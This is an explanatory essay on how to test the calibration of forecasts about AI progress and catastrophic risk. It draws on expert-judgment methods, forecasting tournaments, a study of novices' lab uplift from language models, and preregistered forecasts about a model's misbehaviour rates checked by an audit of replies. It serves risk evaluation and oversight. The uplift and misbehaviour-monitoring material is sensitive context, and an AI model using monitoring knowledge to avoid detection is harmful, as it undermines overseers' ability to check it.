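Engineers and scientists often have to estimate quantities that nobody can yet measure. Roger Cooke developed a method for this, the classical model, which tests experts before relying on their estimates. Along with the questions of real interest, the experts answer about ten questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that she thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure that she thinks it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If she is calibrated, about nine in ten of the true values will fall between her low and high figures, and about half of all the true values will be above her middle estimate.

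The method scores each expert on how plausible her results would be if she were calibrated and on how narrow her ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to decide how much weight her other answers get, so she gains little by giving enormous ranges to be safe.

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports results from 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects such as volcanoes, melting ice sheets and mistakes by air traffic controllers. If all the experts had been calibrated, about 490 should have passed a statistical test at the 5 percent level, but 133 did. In a typical study, the best expert's accuracy score was at least 10,000 times the worst's.

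Chance alone does not explain these differences. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to see how much the experts' scores would vary by chance. The real panel's average accuracy would be expected to exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels by chance in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

The researchers calculated the weights from 80 percent of the questions with known answers and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than a simple average of the experts' estimates in 42 of the 49 studies. It was slightly less well calibrated, but its narrower ranges made up for that.

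This is good evidence that questions with known answers help identify better experts, but weaker evidence for any particular set of weights. In a study of ice sheets, seven experts' weights swung between zero and one depending on which questions the researchers used. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* also acknowledges that researchers can rarely check the weighted answers to the questions they care about.

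A developer could use the method in its own surveys, for example by asking staff how often the current model finishes a given type of task without help. This is worthwhile because METR doubts how well people judge AI's effect on their own work. But ten questions can't test a probability of 1 in 10,000. A calibrated expert expects only one of the ten answers to fall outside her ranges.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) treats extreme events separately. It splits the probability of exceeding an extreme value into two factors, the chance of passing a high threshold and the chance of going much further once past it. For AI incidents, these might be the chance that an incident causes more than $1 million in damage and the chance that, if it does, the damage exceeds $1 billion. A forecaster can be good at estimating the first chance but very bad at estimating the second.

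### How AI forecasters have done

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate forecasting) about threats to humanity and nearer-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent.

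The superforecasters may have made one big mistake instead of four, because the four outcomes had much in common. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they all followed from one underlying cause, faster progress in AI, the chance could have been as high as 2.3 percent.

Experience seems to improve some forecasters' calibration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both experts and superforecasters at first underestimated benchmark progress. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Forecasters have continued to underestimate progress, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters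 Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 expected that by the end of the year, AI could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Forecasts about dangers have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who were close on most benchmarks but expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure. Their median forecast that OpenAI would raise its risk level was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are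 too few to show bad calibration, and the outcomes depended partly on how OpenAI classified its own models.

In contrast, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) found that forecasters had overestimated how much language models would help novices with laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave some of 153 novices access to models and the rest only the internet, then counted how many completed three tasks relevant to building a virus. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with models would complete them, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists expected 40 percent and superforecasters 16 percent, although the panels were small enough for chance to explain some of that gap. Since expert forecasts have been both too high and too low, a regulator can't correct them by always adjusting in one direction.

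### Practising on nearer claims

Nobody can quickly check a developer's estimates of catastrophic risk, but the developer can also make many predictions that will soon prove right or wrong. Before a release, it could predict the number of incidents in the first three months, the results of an outside trial like Active Site's, or the next version's test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead and recording how well each type of forecaster does.

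Calibration is much easier to check for predictions about common events than for claims about catastrophes. Suppose a developer makes 100 independent predictions with 90 percent confidence, and a regulator objects if 16 or more are wrong. The regulator would wrongly object to a calibrated developer only 4 percent of the time. If the developer were right only 80 percent of the time, the regulator would object 87 percent of the time. Somebody other than the developer should choose the questions, because the developer could otherwise fill its record with easy ones.

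Williams and colleagues show how such a system might work, and why the forecasts need dates. On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, they registered their first forecasts for the model and the rules for scoring them. After the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts under the same scoring rules.

The team registered a test of whether the simulation would beat two simpler methods. It did not beat the first, which assumed that nothing would change from the previous model. The second based its forecasts on OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts. Against this method, the March version of the simulation had no statistically significant advantage (*p* = 0.13), but the revised version did (*p* = 0.006). The team then found an error that had weakened the second method, and correcting it raised the p-value from 0.006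 to 0.047. They say that this final result should not count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. Because of the registrations, readers can see the earlier figures as well as the last one.

They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. An audit of about 700,000 replies found none, although this assumes the audit would have detected any new kind that occurred at least ten times. The prediction is a useful example of a checkable claim about unforeseen misbehaviour.

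However, the team registered single figures rather than ranges, so the results show how accurate the forecasts were but not whether the team knew how accurate they would be. If the team had given a 90 percent range for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and was well calibrated, about 18 of the true rates should have fallen inside their ranges.

### Does the skill carry over to catastrophes?

The evidence so far is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. Accurate forecasters are on both sides of the disagreement about those risks, so their track records can't be used to settle it. This doesn't prove that accurate forecasters are bad at judging catastrophes, since nobody knows the right answers.

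Parry and colleagues found much the same. They asked respondents for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent overall and 0.18 percent among the 15 respondents who had best predicted the laboratory trial. The middle half of answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent overall, a factor of 200, and still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent among those 15, a factor of more than 70.

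An estimate of catastrophe risk can rest partly on claims that can be checked sooner. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities. One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Testing can show whether a model has matched the team, but not whether the yearly risk would then be 1.5 percent.

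Suppose a developer has shown through many checked forecasts that a serious incident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. If the chance that one becomes a catastrophe could be anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk of catastrophe is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and the checked forecasts don't narrow that range.

An algorithm that always predicts "no catastrophe" will score almost perfectly until the first one happens. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a similar algorithm, which assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A developer's good record on nearer claims is therefore only a weak reason to trust its catastrophe estimates, although a bad record is a good reason to distrust them.

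### Can a single event have a probability?

Some philosophers and statisticians would say that assigning a probability to such a catastrophe is confused, because a probability is a frequency in a long series of similar trials, such as coin tosses. The release of a particular model in a particular year happens once and either ends in catastrophe or doesn't, so on this view there is no frequency for "1 in 10,000" to match.

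*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) discusses a similar case. President Obama called the evidence that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan "a 55/45 situation", but bin Laden was either there or not. To give such odds a meaning, one could imagine replaying history many times and counting how often he was there. Dawid considers this closer to science fiction than science, since we can observe only one history, though he accepts that it may help people picture a probability.

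A subjectivist replies that the number describes a person's belief, not a frequency. Someone can still check immediately whether a person's beliefs are coherent. For example, a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe through sabotage at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of any catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 has made a mistake that a bettor could exploit. A proper scoring rule also gives the developer a reason to state its real belief, even about a single event.

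But coherence permits almost any number. One developer can coherently say 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10 million. If no catastrophe happens, their scores will differ only slightly, and if a severe enough one does, nobody may survive to score them. A forecaster's own confidence isn't much help either. Belot notes Dawid's proof that a Bayesian forecaster is always certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Yet an opponent who could choose the weather for occasional stretches could always spoil her calibration. Belot accepts that this is remote from practical statistics, because it concerns infinite sequences, but it shows that a forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated is no evidence that she will be.

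The other reply is to put the event in a reference class, a group of similar events whose frequency is known. The group is hard to choose. Suppose developers have released 100 models without a catastrophe, but only three were about as capable as the next one. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods puts the chance of catastrophe from the next release at 1 in 102 if all 100 models belong in the group, and at 1 in 5 if only the three do. Neither figure is a believable estimate of the real risk, and we can't tell from the record which group is right. A narrower group resembles the new model more closely but contains fewer cases, and a group that matched it in every respect would contain only the model itself.

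Dawid also works in the other direction, starting with individual probabilities and requiring them to match frequencies in every group that the available information can pick out. This gives each event essentially one correct probability relative to that information, but usually nobody can calculate it. He concludes that individual risk remains deeply problematic philosophically but can still be useful in practice. Because the correct probability depends on the information used, a safety claim of "1 in 10,000" is incomplete without the evidence behind it. A reviewer who knew in February 2026 that Anthropic's classifiers were off on some platforms should have given a higher risk than the company did for the same models on the same day.
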